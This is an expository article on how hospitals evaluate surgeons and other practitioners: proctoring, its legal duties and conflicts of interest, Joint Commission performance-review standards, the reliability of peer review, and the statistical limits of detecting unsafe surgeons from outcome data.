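In California, at least, the law does not generally require a proctor who sees a mistake coming in the operating room to prevent it. In 1980 Kenneth Hoek, an orthopaedic surgeon, proctored another surgeon during two operations on Frances Clarke, at two hospitals. He looked at her X-rays and discussed the plan beforehand, then watched from outside the sterile field. Clarke alleged that the operating surgeons' negligence had injured her, and she sued Hoek for failing to intervene. Two medical experts supported her, stating that a proctor must step in when surgery falls below the accepted standard.

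In *Clarke v. Hoek* (1985), the California Court of Appeal held that Hoek, who proctored Clarke's surgery, owed her no duty of care. He was not her doctor, he had agreed with the hospitals only to observe and report, and the law does not generally require bystanders to rescue people they have not endangered. He had not scrubbed in, so intervening would have risked infecting Clarke, and it might have been battery because she had not consented to his operating on her. The court also feared that liability would deter unpaid proctors and make the rest less candid. One of Clarke's surgeons testified that he had proctored many times and had never intervened or heard of a proctor who did.

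The consent argument is the weakest of these, because a hospital could ask the patient in advance whether the proctor may take over. Patients often do not know that there is a proctor. The court noted that California's confidentiality rules for peer review generally keep this from them, and Clarke found out only because the surgeon mentioned it to her husband. The ruling also depends on the fact that Hoek was unpaid and took no part in the surgery. A proctor who is paid or takes part in the surgery would find it harder to rely on. The hospital still has its own duty to check that its surgeons are competent.

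Hospital policies can fill some of the gaps. At Stanford Health Care, the proctor has no duty to intervene but may give emergency care. Otherwise, he must promptly tell the department chief about any concern, and the chief can restrict the surgeon or suspend her privileges. The policy makes the proctor an agent of the hospital, which will defend and indemnify him if someone sues over what he did or failed to do in that role. The AAFP wants hospitals to cover proctors against claims of battery. It also wants them to cover the proctored doctor for damages that result from following the proctor's orders, because she could otherwise have to pay for his mistake.

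Sometimes a proctor cannot lawfully intervene. In 2015 Stephen Pettitt became the first patient in Britain to have the mitral valve in his heart repaired with a robot, at the Freeman Hospital in Newcastle. Two proctors left during the operation, and Pettitt later died of its complications. BBC News' *Newcastle robot surgery inquest* reports that the surgeon had received no one-to-one training on the robot. The proctors could not have intervened even if they had stayed, because they were not registered with the General Medical Council. The inquest heard that Pettitt would probably have survived conventional surgery, which carried a 1% to 2% risk of death. The coroner called on the hospital trust to adopt a policy on proctors.

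### Who chooses and pays the proctor

At Stanford Health Care, the chief of the department or service acts as proctor unless they assign a colleague. Proctors must hold unrestricted privileges for any procedure they observe and may not charge a fee. The American Academy of Family Physicians recommends that hospital bylaws require every member of the medical staff to proctor occasionally. If no member is suitable, the hospital should find a proctor elsewhere and pay the expenses.

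Colleagues who proctor a new doctor have the same conflicts of interest as the doctors on a credentials committee, but the hospital may be relying on a single proctor's report. A chief who recruited the new doctor may also want her to succeed. Stanford lets a practitioner request a different proctor if disagreements could prevent her from finishing proctoring satisfactorily. This protects her from a hostile proctor but doesn't address bias in her favor.

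The surgeon also has some influence over what the proctor sees, because she has to tell him about each case and she decides whom to operate on. Huntington Health limits her choice by requiring proctoring for her first cases at the hospital, but she can still schedule her easiest patients first.

When a hospital acquires a new machine, it may have no qualified proctor on staff, so the manufacturer often supplies one. Harji, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling robotic surgery*, held a focus group in November 2022 with ten surgeons who proctored robotic bowel operations in Britain and Ireland. Manufacturers had selected and paid all of them. The proctors described their job as teaching established surgeons to use the machine, which made them closer to preceptors than to evaluators. But the companies also expected them to sign surgeons off as competent.

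This arrangement caused several problems. The proctors did not select the surgeons, and they occasionally found it difficult to sign off one who had mastered the basics of the robot but operated poorly with it. They wanted the wider profession to share that decision. Manufacturers sometimes expected them to demonstrate instruments they did not use themselves. "You have to work out where your loyalty lies," one said. They were also unsure who was responsible for the patient. In the discussion, they agreed that they should not perform parts of the operation for a struggling surgeon, but might urge a switch to keyhole or open surgery. Yet in a questionnaire, five of the ten described a style that included taking the controls when problems arose. None reported a consent process that specifically covered the proctor's role.

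The company that wants surgeons to start soon also chooses the person who decides whether they are ready, a conflict of interest that does not depend on the country. Ten volunteers cannot represent all robotic proctors, however, and British hospitals grant privileges differently from American ones. Japan formally requires proctors in robotic urology to have specialist certification, at least 40 robotic prostate or bladder removals as primary surgeon, a publication or conference presentation, and a training seminar, according to *Fundamental kinematic indicators predict surgical expertise and clinical outcomes in robot-assisted surgery*.

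### Proctored cases and the learning curve

*Are current credentialing requirements for robotic surgery adequate to ensure surgeon proficiency?* (2021) compared the robotic surgery policies of 42 American hospitals. Most required a set number of proctored cases, averaging 3.24 and ranging from one to ten, and few described objective assessment of the surgeon's performance. The Society of Urologic Robotic Surgeons recommends three to five cases, according to *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, and the proctors in Harji's focus group typically supervised one to five. The numbers can be low in other kinds of surgery too. At both hospitals in the Clarke case, Hoek was to observe ten orthopaedic operations before reporting.

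A learning curve shows how a surgeon's results improve as she does more operations. Estimates of its length in robotic surgery vary widely. In gynaecology, studies have found that proficiency takes anywhere from 10 to 100 procedures, according to *Recommendations for a standardised educational program in robot assisted gynaecological surgery*. For bowel surgery, one of Harji's proctors, an experienced surgeon, gave a personal estimate of 40 to 80 cases, with 100 as a safe figure. Part of the variation probably comes from what researchers measure, since operating times may level off long before complication rates do.

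According to an expert consensus cited in *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, experience in keyhole surgery, simulation and structured proctoring can shorten the learning curve from more than 150 cases to as few as 12 to 15 for selected procedures.

Three proctored cases therefore cover less than a third of even the shortest estimate, and only a few per cent of the longer ones. Surgeons do most of their learning on patients after the proctor has gone, and it can take years. The 34 hospitals with policies on how surgeons keep their robotic privileges required an average of about seven cases a year. A surgeon who did no more than that would need over five years to reach 40 cases.

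Hospitals have reasonable grounds for requiring only three proctored cases. They expect a proctor to stay until the surgeon is safe enough to continue alone, not until she has stopped improving, and established surgeons already know the operation. Proctors are also scarce. Requiring 40 proctored cases would occupy a second specialist for weeks and might prevent smaller hospitals from starting at all. But this argument depends on three cases being enough to tell whether a surgeon is safe.

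### What a few clean cases prove

Suppose a surgeon has the same probability *p* of a serious failure in every operation, and one operation does not affect the next. Her chance of completing *n* operations without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If she does so, the 95% upper bound on her failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance is 5%, or 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). At any higher rate, her chance of having no failures would be below 5%.

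| Cases without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance that a surgeon who fails in 10% of cases has a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 73% |
| 5 | 45% | 59% |
| 10 | 26% | 35% |
| 20 | 14% | 12% |
| 100 | 3% | below 0.01% |

If a surgeon has no failures in *n* consecutive cases, the upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence is roughly 3/*n* for large *n*. A hospital would need 59 consecutive cases without a failure to show with this confidence that the surgeon fails in fewer than 5% of cases, and 299 to show fewer than 1%.

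A proctor can learn little from outcomes alone. In Birkmeyer's study of hospital volume, the death rates for pancreatic surgery were 16.3% at the lowest-volume hospitals and 3.8% at the highest-volume ones. A surgeon with the higher rate would still have a 41% chance of five survivors in a row, compared with 82% for a surgeon with the lower rate. Most operations are far safer, so good and bad surgeons are even harder to tell apart by their first few results. These percentages also apply only if the proctored patients are typical. If the surgeon started with easy cases, the proctor learns little about her results with difficult ones, even if every patient survives.

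A proctor has to judge technique and decisions rather than the outcome alone. An operation has one outcome but many steps to assess, so a proctor can notice poor handling of tissue even in a patient who recovers well. The American Academy of Family Physicians likewise holds that hospitals should verify competence by evaluating performance, not by counting an arbitrary number of procedures.

Assessors can rate observed procedures fairly consistently if they have a structured scoring system. In Thai and colleagues' review, 16 of the 18 studies that tested agreement between observers found it at least moderate. Six studies calculated how many observations a reliable evaluation needs, with estimates ranging from one assessor watching three procedures to three assessors rating seven. These numbers are feasible for a hospital that asks for three to ten proctored cases.

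But those assessors had usually practised with the scoring system. In Gupta and colleagues' 2012 study of polyp removal, trained assessors agreed only modestly (a kappa of 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), while untrained ones hardly agreed (0.07) and could not tell experts from non-experts. Stanford's policy requires proctors to hold privileges for the procedure but does not require training in assessing others. In Harji's group, three of the ten had never taken a course in training others.

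It is also unclear how much good scores mean for patients. Only four of the 32 studies compared scores with other measures of quality, and none tested whether peer evaluation improved patients' outcomes. Colonoscopists who scored well for careful inspection found more precancerous growths, but those who were skilled at removing polyps were no better at finding them. This supports the Joint Commission's insistence on a plan for each privilege, since a proctor who has seen a doctor do one part of a procedure well should not assume that the doctor does the rest well.

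Surgical robots could supply more objective evidence because they can record the surgeon's movements. The Japanese kinematic study used hand-controller positions recorded once a second while surgeons joined the bladder to the urethra in 98 operations. It linked the movement patterns to expertise and clinical outcomes. These measurements would not show whether the patient needed the operation.

### Do people perform differently when someone is watching?

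A surgeon normally knows when her proctor is in the room. If she takes more care than usual, even an accurate report from the proctor will overstate how carefully she works alone.

The most direct evidence comes from a colonoscopy study by Rex and colleagues (2010), included in the review by Thai and colleagues. Doctors who knew that a camera was recording them inspected the bowel for longer and with better technique, although nobody gave them any feedback. They were evidently capable of more thorough examinations than they usually performed.

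Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals*, looked for a similar effect across whole hospitals. Joint Commission surveyors arrive without warning and spend several days watching staff. The researchers compared Medicare patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during the week of a survey with those admitted in the three weeks before and after it, between 2008 and 2012. Because hospitals could not choose the date, the two groups should have been similar. Within 30 days of admission, 7.03% of patients admitted in survey weeks died, compared with 7.21% in the other weeks, and the difference after adjustment was 0.12 percentage points. At major teaching hospitals the death rates were 5.93% and 6.41%.

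The effect is small, and the study does not identify what staff did differently. It also concerns inspectors observing a hospital, whereas a proctor observes one surgeon, so a credentials committee cannot use it to decide how far to discount a favourable report. Being observed could also worsen a surgeon's performance, if the surgeon is nervous about operating in front of a rival.

Still, both studies suggest that proctoring is better at detecting surgeons who cannot do an operation than those who can but are often careless, because a careless surgeon can concentrate while a proctor is watching. A hospital can partly avoid this problem by reviewing charts or recordings that the surgeon did not know would be selected, and it can continue these reviews long after proctoring ends.

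## How is performance reviewed once supervision ends?

After the general surgeon finishes her initial evaluation, nobody routinely watches her operate. The hospital follows her work mainly through records of which operations she does, how her patients fare, whether her notes are complete and whether anyone complains about her. This review, called ongoing professional practice evaluation (OPPE), continues for as long as she holds privileges. If it raises a concern, the hospital can put the affected privilege under focused evaluation (FPPE) again.

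### What the standard requires, and how often

The Joint Commission's 2026 standard on OPPE, MS.18.02.03, requires hospitals to have a clearly defined process for periodically evaluating every practitioner with privileges. Each department decides which types of data to collect, and the medical staff approves them. The hospital must use the results to decide whether to continue, limit or revoke a privilege, at renewal or earlier.

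Surgeons therefore choose the measures used to judge them. They know best which complications reflect the surgeon's performance, but they could also choose measures on which everybody does well. The standard guards against this only by requiring the medical staff's approval, and a paediatrician who votes on the list may not know enough about bowel surgery to object.

The 2026 text names no measures, but the 2023 version, the Joint Commission's *MS.08.01.03*, suggested several, including procedure outcomes, blood and drug use, test requests, length of stay, and rates of illness and death. The Joint Commission's *Ongoing Professional Practice Evaluation (OPPE)*, guidance last reviewed in 2022, tells hospitals to combine figures with judgements, as in FPPE. Someone with essentially equal qualifications should review data on the quality of care. OPPE also covers work in hospital-owned clinics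 and doctors' offices, even if a separate record system makes the data harder to collect.

The Joint Commission has loosened its rule on how often performance must be reviewed. In 2008 it expected reviews more than once a year, preferably every six months. According to the law firm Horty Springer (2012), the Commission accepted intervals of three, six or nine months in a March 2010 update but added that twelve months "would be periodic rather than ongoing". The firm was advising a hospital whose surveyor had insisted on six months although its policy specified nine. Under the 2022 guidance, the medical staff decides how often to collect data but must review them at least every twelve months.

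The time between renewals has also lengthened. Even (2024), in *The Joint Commission 2024 Medical Staff Update*, advised hospitals on moving from two-year privileges to the three-year maximum. A surgeon reviewed every six months would have had four reports on file at a two-year renewal. On today's minimum schedule, she would have three after three years, so the hospital would be reviewing her work half as often.

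The NPDB query is still due every two years, so a hospital with three-year terms must also make one between renewals. Missed queries were among the ten medical staff faults that surveyors cited most often in 2025. Vargas suggests that hospitals use the data bank's continuous query option.

### A surgeon's report and a psychiatrist's

Suppose the surgeon has now had full privileges for a year. Her annual report might look like this (all figures, including the thresholds, are invented).

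| Measure | Her result | Threshold for a closer look |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 84 gallbladder, 61 hernia, 40 bowel | Fewer than 10 of any kind |
| Wound infections after bowel surgery | 5 of 40 (12.5%) | Above 10% |
| Unplanned returns to the operating room | 2 of 185 (1.1%) | Above 3% |
| Admission histories and examinations recorded within 24 hours | 97% | Below 95% |
| Charts in which a second surgeon agreed with the decision to operate | 10 of 10 | Any disagreement |
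| Breaches of the code of conduct | 0 | Any |

A department can count most of what it wants to know about some doctors, but a hospital psychiatrist's performance is harder to measure. Her patients seldom have complications that anyone can attribute to a particular day's work, and a suicide months after discharge is rare and hard to trace to one decision. Length of stay is easy to measure but is a poor guide to quality, since a short stay could mean good treatment or a premature discharge.

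A psychiatry department can instead measure whether its members take the steps that good care requires. It might count how often a psychiatrist records a suicide risk assessment before discharge, checks lithium levels in patients taking the drug, or explains in the chart why a patient needs two antipsychotic drugs at once. A second psychiatrist could read ten charts a year and judge whether the diagnosis fits the recorded symptoms and the treatment fits the diagnosis. Nurses on the ward can report how the psychiatrist deals with frightened or aggressive patients. The Joint Commission accepts all these types of evidence, but chart reviews take a specialist's time, whereas software can calculate the surgeon's infection rate.

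### From a figure to a case

In the invented report, the surgeon exceeds only the infection threshold. With one fewer infection, she would have had four in 40 operations, exactly 10%, and would not have exceeded it. The rate alone cannot show whether she is careless, unlucky or treating sicker patients, so the department uses it mainly to decide which charts to read.

Another bowel surgeon then reads the five charts. He might find that three patients arrived as emergencies with a perforated bowel, which makes infection much more likely, and that the anaesthesia team gave the other two their antibiotic late. The department would record that the surgeon under review needs no further evaluation and take up the timing of antibiotics with the anaesthetists. He might instead find that the join she made in the bowel had leaked in four of the five patients. The department could then begin an FPPE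 of her bowel surgery, with a colleague observing her next cases, while she continued to repair hernias as before.

A single event can be serious enough to trigger a review. Standard MS.18.02.01 requires the medical staff to define clearly what triggers focused monitoring, which can be a single incident or a trend. For example, a hospital might review every case in which a surgeon operates on the wrong side of the body, rather than wait for a second case to establish a trend. Even's list of the common faults of 2023 includes triggers that hospitals had never clearly defined and triggers that practitioners had met without anyone acting.

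The 2022 guidance describes four possible results of a review. The hospital may find that the practitioner is performing as expected, begin an FPPE, revoke a privilege that is no longer required, or suspend that privilege and the related data collection until the practitioner asks for the privilege back. The last two options are administrative and imply no criticism. Without them, a surgeon who has stopped removing spleens would keep permission to do so with no recent evidence that she still can.

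### What accreditors found in 2025

Joint Commission surveyors carried out 2,076 hospital surveys in 2025 and recorded 65,540 faults, about 32 per survey. Vargas counts 1,638 that concerned the medical staff, found in 973 of the surveys, or nearly half. The most frequently cited item was failure to follow the medical staff's own bylaws and policies, often because a patient's history and examination were incomplete. The three requirements of the OPPE standard came next, which are to have a process, collect the data and use them. They also ranked second to fourth in 2023 and 2024, in a slightly different order.

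Many hospitals collected data that were too general. They used the same measures for every practitioner, such as completion of records, length of stay and readmissions, and had none specific to anaesthesia, psychiatry or radiology. In some hospitals, the departments had never chosen their measures. An anaesthetist with a perfect score for completing records could have repeated difficulty managing patients' airways, and the report would not show it. Some hospitals had figures only for a whole group, which can hide one poor performer among several good ones.

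Other hospitals had no data when renewal came. Some had a policy of reviewing practitioners every six months but reviewed them only every two years, at reappointment. Surveyors found files without any OPPE records, particularly for advanced practice nurses, telemedicine practitioners and people who seldom worked at the hospital. Even describes a related fault from 2023, in which hospitals kept data only when something had gone wrong. An empty file at such a hospital could mean either that the practitioner had done well or that nobody had checked.

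Some departments relied on the chief's opinion, or a checklist the chief had filled in, without any objective data. The Joint Commission accepts judgement as evidence, including recommendations from peers and conversations with nurses, but a chief's unsupported approval is weaker evidence because nobody else can check the reasons for it.

The problem of practitioners working outside their privileges rose from eighth place in 2024 to fifth in 2025. OPPE can easily miss it, because an operation that a surgeon has no permission to perform will improve her figures if it goes well. Vargas recommends that hospitals separately check a random sample of each practitioner's procedures against that practitioner's list of privileges.

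ACHC, a smaller accreditor, found much the same. Its *Surveyor Newsletter 2025* gives a citation frequency of 26% for ACHC's OPPE standard. Surveyors found files with missing indicators, indicators that were not specific to the specialty, and hospitals that had collected the data but never sent them to the credentials committee, which therefore could not have considered them when recommending renewal.

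It is less clear how dangerous these faults are. In its analysis of 2025 surveys, the Joint Commission (2026) ranked standards by the number, risk and extent of faults, and OPPE was not among the top five in clinical areas. Infection control came first and medication second, followed by nursing policies, resuscitation equipment and assessments before anaesthesia. This is partly because medical staff faults made up only 2.5% of the total. A surveyor can also see at once how an expired defibrillator pad might kill someone, but the harm from a missing performance report depends on whether the practitioner is unsafe, which the hospital has not established.

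### Practitioners with few cases

A urologist who covers one weekend a month may do only three operations a year at a hospital. That is too few for any percentage to be meaningful, but the hospital still has to decide whether to renew his privileges. He may do two hundred operations a year elsewhere, but if he does little surgery anywhere, the hospital has more reason to look closely at him than at a busy colleague, because low volume is linked to worse results.

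The hospital can ask for those data. As in FPPE, outside data may supplement local data but may not replace the process for collecting local data. The hospital should check that they are relevant, recent and accurate before using them. Two hospitals that share a Medicare certification number count as one organisation, so data from either are local. If hospitals in the same chain have separate certification numbers, data from one may only supplement the other's.

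Local data matter because a surgeon's results depend partly on the hospital's nurses, equipment and intensive care, so figures from a large teaching hospital may not predict her results in a small one. Requiring local data also prevents two hospitals from each relying on the other to monitor her.

The hospital might review all three of the urologist's cases, since there are so few, and ask the nurses who worked with him what they saw. It would then add the other hospital's figures. If there is still too little evidence at renewal, the medical staff turns to peer recommendations. Under the 2026 edition of the Joint Commission's *Hospital Accreditation Survey Process Guide*, surveyors ask how the medical staff appraises members who treated no patients during the period or did not use a particular privilege. Vargas mentions hospitals that required alternative data for low-volume practitioners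 but never obtained it.

Peer recommendations are the weakest of these substitutes. The urologist's referees may know him well and like him, and they have little to gain from writing an unfavourable letter. If nobody knows how well he performs a procedure he rarely uses, the hospital can suspend the privilege until he needs it again.

### How reliable is a colleague's judgement?

OPPE figures and triggers usually lead to peer review, in which a practitioner of the same profession reads a case and judges the care. Hospitals find these cases through incident reports, complaints, serious events and lists of triggers such as an unexpected death. Some departments also review a random sample of cases. In radiology, a second radiologist traditionally re-reads a scan and grades any error in the first report on a numerical scale. The hospital can then calculate an error rate for each radiologist and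 include it in OPPE.

Goldman (1992), in *The Reliability of Peer Assessments of Quality of Care*, examined the published studies and concluded that doctors' agreement about the quality of care was only slightly better than chance. Most studies of proctoring found at least moderate agreement, but the task was different. Those assessors watched a procedure and scored each step, while a reviewer who reads a chart has to reconstruct days of care from other people's notes and then make an overall judgement, often without a fixed list of questions.

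Structured questions and training do not eliminate disagreement between reviewers. In Hayward and Hofer's *Estimating Hospital Deaths Due to Medical Errors* (2001), 14 trained internists carried out 383 reviews of 111 deaths at American veterans' hospitals, using a structured form to rate whether better care could have prevented each death. The reliability of two reviewers' combined rating was 0.34, where 1 would mean that the ratings reflected only real differences between cases and 0 would mean that they reflected only chance and differences between reviewers.

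If one reviewer's reliability is *r*, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average of *n* independent reviewers as *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). A value of 0.34 for two reviewers therefore implies about 0.2 for one. To reach 0.8, a level that researchers often require of tests used to judge individuals, a hospital would need about 16 reviewers for each case, but hospitals commonly assign one or two. The calculation applies to judgements about preventable deaths. Reviewers might agree more about a simpler question, such as whether a surgeon gave an antibiotic on time, which is a good reason to ask simpler questions where possible.

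Knowing the outcome also distorts judgement. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) gave 112 anaesthetists accounts of 21 cases in which a patient had been injured. Each case had two versions, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings for the care by 31 percentage points.

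Hospitals mostly select cases for review because something went wrong, so reviewers nearly always know that the outcome was bad. A practitioner whose patient died may get a harsher review than a colleague who made the same mistake and whose patient recovered. With extra work, a hospital can limit this bias by mixing in cases with good outcomes, or by removing the outcome from the file before the reviewer reads it, at least when the decision under review came early in the patient's stay.

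### Review without blame

Even a reliable reviewer may be unwilling to criticise a colleague. *Optimizing Professional Practice Evaluation to Enable a Nonpunitive Learning Health System Approach* (Sandborg, Hartman and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem in the traditional peer review at Lucile Packard Children's Hospital, a Stanford hospital in California with about 360 beds. Committee members hesitated to attribute an error to someone in their own specialty, probably because they had to keep working together. When a case involved several specialties, each blamed the others.

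Advocates of non-punitive review argue that a hospital learns more about its errors when clinicians do not fear losing their privileges. Some evidence from radiology supports this. According to Sandborg and colleagues, scoring individual radiologists led to under-reporting of errors and very rarely identified a poor performer. Some radiology departments replaced scoring with "peer learning", in which radiologists submit instructive cases, reviewers describe the lesson instead of giving a grade, and the radiologist who read the case gets confidential feedback. Reports of errors then increased, probably because radiologists disclosed more errors rather than made more.

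The children's hospital extended the idea to all its specialties by separating the two purposes of review. Twelve committees, most of which cover one specialty or a group of them, now look for faults in systems, teamwork and decision-making without attributing them to individuals. They dropped labels such as "error in judgment". If a case raises a concern about one practitioner's competence, the committee refers that concern to a separate group and continues to review the rest of the case. The separate group includes leaders of the medical staff, the practitioner's chief and experts in the field. It meets at least three times to examine the concern, hear from the practitioner and decide what to do. A third process deals with disruptive behaviour.

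From 2016 to 2019, the committees reviewed an average of 207 cases a year and implemented 29 improvement plans. The hospital carried out only two to four competence reviews and about seven behaviour reviews a year. The article gives their combined share of the total as 0.5%, but this is an arithmetic error, since ten of 217 is 4.6%.

This low share could mean that most errors come from faulty systems, but it could equally reflect the committees' purpose. Their leaders decide when to refer a colleague, and the old reluctance to blame colleagues may now be a reluctance to refer them. A surgeon who makes one avoidable mistake in each of four cases might also escape notice if the committee finds a plausible system fault every time. To catch such a surgeon, the hospital would need to record who was involved in each case, even if the committees never discuss that record. The hospital does keep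 some data on individuals in OPPE, including patient grievances, behavioural incidents and measures that each clinical chief selects.

Of the 142 people who received a survey, all of whom took part in the committees, 104 responded. On average, they rated the new process 4.2 out of 5 for being non-punitive and 4.0 for being an improvement. Practitioners whose cases came under review might have answered differently, and the hospital did not measure whether care became safer.

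The Netherlands separates the two purposes more completely. Since 2020, Dutch doctors have had to collect feedback from colleagues every five years, discuss it with a trained person who has no authority over them, and draw up a development plan. *Designing a system for performance appraisal* (Bindels, Boerebach and colleagues, 2021) describes how an Amsterdam teaching hospital organised this as a two-hour conversation with a fellow doctor. The hospital records that the conversation took place, but the doctor decides whether to share the outcome with anyone, including her superior. Doctors who took part rated the sessions highly, though nobody had yet studied the long-term effects.

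An American hospital could offer such conversations in addition to OPPE but not instead of it, because it has to use OPPE results when it decides on privileges. The Dutch scheme does not aim to detect doctors who perform badly, and other procedures exist for that purpose.

### Does it change anything?

No study seems to establish whether FPPE or OPPE has reduced deaths or complications, or how often either has changed a decision about privileges. The nearest evidence is indirect. Sandborg and colleagues report how many competence reviews their hospital held but not how many ended in a restriction. Accreditors record whether a hospital has a process and uses it, so a hospital could pass every survey without ever identifying an unsafe practitioner.

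A trial would now be difficult in the United States because accredited hospitals have all had to run OPPE since 2007, leaving no comparison group. Researchers could still compare hospitals that review practitioners every six months with those that review them annually, or follow what happens after a practitioner crosses a threshold. Either study would help show whether the longer intervals the Joint Commission now permits have made any difference.

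Reliable cost figures also seem to be missing. At the children's hospital, case review alone involves 12 committees, each with two clinical leaders and a quality manager, and about a fifth of the hospital's clinically active practitioners take part. OPPE also requires someone to extract data for every practitioner and someone qualified to interpret them. A hospital can reduce this work by using measures its record system already produces, but these are often the generic ones that surveyors criticise.

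## Can outcome data identify an unsafe practitioner?

The five wound infections in the general surgeon's hypothetical report could have resulted from carelessness, bad luck or sicker patients. Statistical methods can partly separate these explanations. They work well for common events and for hospitals with many patients, but seldom for deaths among one surgeon's patients, because most surgeons do too few operations and most patients survive.

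### Adjusting for sicker patients

Risk adjustment starts with a statistical model fitted to the records of earlier patients. The model uses facts known before the operation, such as age and kidney function, to estimate each patient's chance of dying. The sum of these chances across a surgeon's patients is the number of deaths to expect if that surgeon performs as well as the average surgeon in the records.

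Suppose a surgeon operates on 50 patients in a year, 40 with a 1% risk of death and 10 with a 6% risk. The expected number of deaths is 40 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.06 = 1. If two patients die, the ratio of observed to expected deaths (O/E) is 2. For a colleague who operates on 50 patients with a 1% risk, the expected number is 0.5. If one of them dies, the colleague's ratio is also 2, although the colleague's raw death rate is 2% and the surgeon's is 4%.

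Adjusting for patients' risk can change which surgeons appear unsafe. *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (Steiner, Cook and colleagues, 2000) examined 6,994 heart operations at one British centre, where the predicted risk of death ranged from 2.5% to 86%. Trainee surgeons lost 2.5% of their patients, compared with 6.6% for the whole centre. Without risk adjustment, the monitoring method flagged the trainees as unusually good and one experienced surgeon as unusually bad. Both signals disappeared after adjustment, because the trainees had been given straightforward cases and the experienced surgeon difficult ones.

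The adjustment could not correct for everything. If a trainee's operation ran into serious difficulty, a senior surgeon took over and the centre counted the case as the senior surgeon's. The risk score also omitted lung disease and the technical difficulty of the coronary arteries. Both affect risk, but the surgeon assesses them, so a surgeon who exaggerated them could always appear to do better than predicted. Omitting them makes the score harder to manipulate but less fair to surgeons who accept difficult cases.

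### Funnel plots

A funnel plot shows whether a result is further from the average than chance would easily explain. Each surgeon or hospital is a dot, with the number of operations along the bottom and the death rate or observed-to-expected (O/E) ratio up the side. Two curved lines mark the range that chance would usually produce. They are far apart where there are few operations and converge as the number grows, forming a funnel. By a common convention, an average performer has a 2.5% chance of landing above the upper line.

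If the average death rate is 2%, a surgeon with 50 patients would be above the funnel plot's upper limit only if at least four died (8%). The threshold would be nine deaths among 200 patients (4.5%) and 30 among 1,000 (3%). A surgeon who lost three of 50 patients, three times the expected number, would still be within the limit.

### Too few operations

Suppose a surgeon does 50 operations a year, each with an expected mortality of 2%, and her true rate doubles to 4%. Her hospital reviews anyone with four or more deaths in a year. At the expected rate, she would have about a 2% chance of reaching four deaths through bad luck. At the doubled rate, the chance is still only about 14%, so the hospital would not review her in about six years out of seven.

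If the hospital reviewed anyone with three deaths, it would detect a doubled death rate 32% of the time, but the false-alarm rate would rise to 8%. Even a trigger of four deaths produces more false alarms than correct ones when few surgeons are unsafe. In a group of 100 surgeons, five of whom have a doubled death rate, it would flag an average of 1.7 sound surgeons and 0.7 unsafe ones a year.

A hospital is more likely to detect an unsafe practitioner if it has data on more operations or if it counts an outcome more common than death. Each trigger in this table has a false-alarm rate of about 2%.

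| Operations | Expected rate | True rate | Events that trigger review | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | 4% | 4 | 14% |
| 100 | 2% | 4% | 6 | 21% |
| 200 | 2% | 4% | 9 | 41% |
| 50 | 10% | 20% | 10 | 56% |
| 200 | 10% | 20% | 30 | 97% |

At 50 operations a year, the surgeon would need four years to reach 200, and the hospital would still probably miss the doubled death rate. Fifty operations give the hospital a better than even chance of noticing that a 10% complication rate has doubled. But complications are harder to count than deaths, because doctors can disagree about whether a red wound is infected, and the surgeon may record the complications herself.

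Surgeons' actual workloads are often even smaller. When England's National Health Service (NHS) began publishing death rates for named surgeons in 2013, Walker, Neuburger and colleagues calculated how many operations were needed to identify poor performers reliably. A heart surgeon did around 100 operations a year, but a bowel cancer surgeon typically did about ten, according to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Public reporting of death rates is unlikely to identify poorly performing surgeons* (2013). Bowel cancer surgeons would typically have to do ten times as many operations a year for the data to reveal even 60% of the poor performers among them.

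Pooling several years of data helped some specialties much more than others. Over three years, about three-quarters of surgeons did enough heart or hip fracture operations for the figures to identify poor performance. The share was only 17% for bowel cancer operations and 9% for operations to remove the gullet or stomach, and even five years of data raised it to only about a third in those two groups. The researchers recommended publishing results for the team or hospital where most surgeons do too few operations. Those figures are more reliable, but a hospital deciding on one surgeon's privileges still needs information about that surgeon's own performance.

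Harrison, Drake and colleagues (2016), in *Individual surgeon mortality rates*, later examined the published death rates for six kinds of operation, covering more than 3,000 British surgeons. All but one surgeon had acceptable results. In thyroid and weight-loss surgery, fewer than one patient in 1,000 died, so a surgeon would probably not do enough operations in a career to give a good chance of detecting a death rate five times the average. Harrison and colleagues concluded that a death rate within the expected range is not reliable evidence of acceptable performance.

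For colon cancer, where the typical surgeon had 55 operations over three years and 3% of patients died, they estimated a 20% chance of detecting a surgeon whose death rate had tripled. That estimate is probably too low. Their formula sets the limit at seven deaths in 55 operations, which an average surgeon would reach only about 0.1% of the time. A limit of five deaths has the 2.5% false-alarm rate they describe, and would detect 56% of surgeons whose death rate had tripled but only 23% of those whose rate had doubled.

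American data that include complications have similar limits. *The Effect of Feedback on Surgeon Performance* cites an analysis by Quinn and colleagues, which used 30 months of records from a detailed surgical registry and covered 2,724 doctors at 51 Illinois hospitals. The median reliability of seven outcome measures was 0.1, meaning that only about a tenth of the variation in doctors' figures reflected real differences between them.

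### A chart that updates after every operation

With an annual count, a hospital may also not notice until December that a surgeon's results worsened in February. Woodall and Steiner warn in *Debate* that collecting data for a funnel plot can delay detection. But if the hospital simply checks the same plot after every operation, even an average surgeon will eventually cross the line by chance.

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, is designed for repeated checking. E. S. Page developed it in 1954 for factories, and Steiner and colleagues adapted it to account for differences in patients' risk. Their chart keeps a running total of evidence that a surgeon's results have worsened by a chosen amount, in this case a doubling of the odds of death.

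Each operation's score is added to the total. Suppose the model gives a patient a probability *p* of dying. If the surgeon's odds of losing a patient have doubled, that probability becomes 2*p*/(1 + *p*). A death is therefore 2/(1 + *p*) times as likely as under normal performance, and survival is 1/(1 + *p*) times as likely. The score is the natural logarithm of the ratio for the outcome that occurred, so a death adds ln(2/(1 + *p*)) and a survival subtracts ln(1 + *p*).

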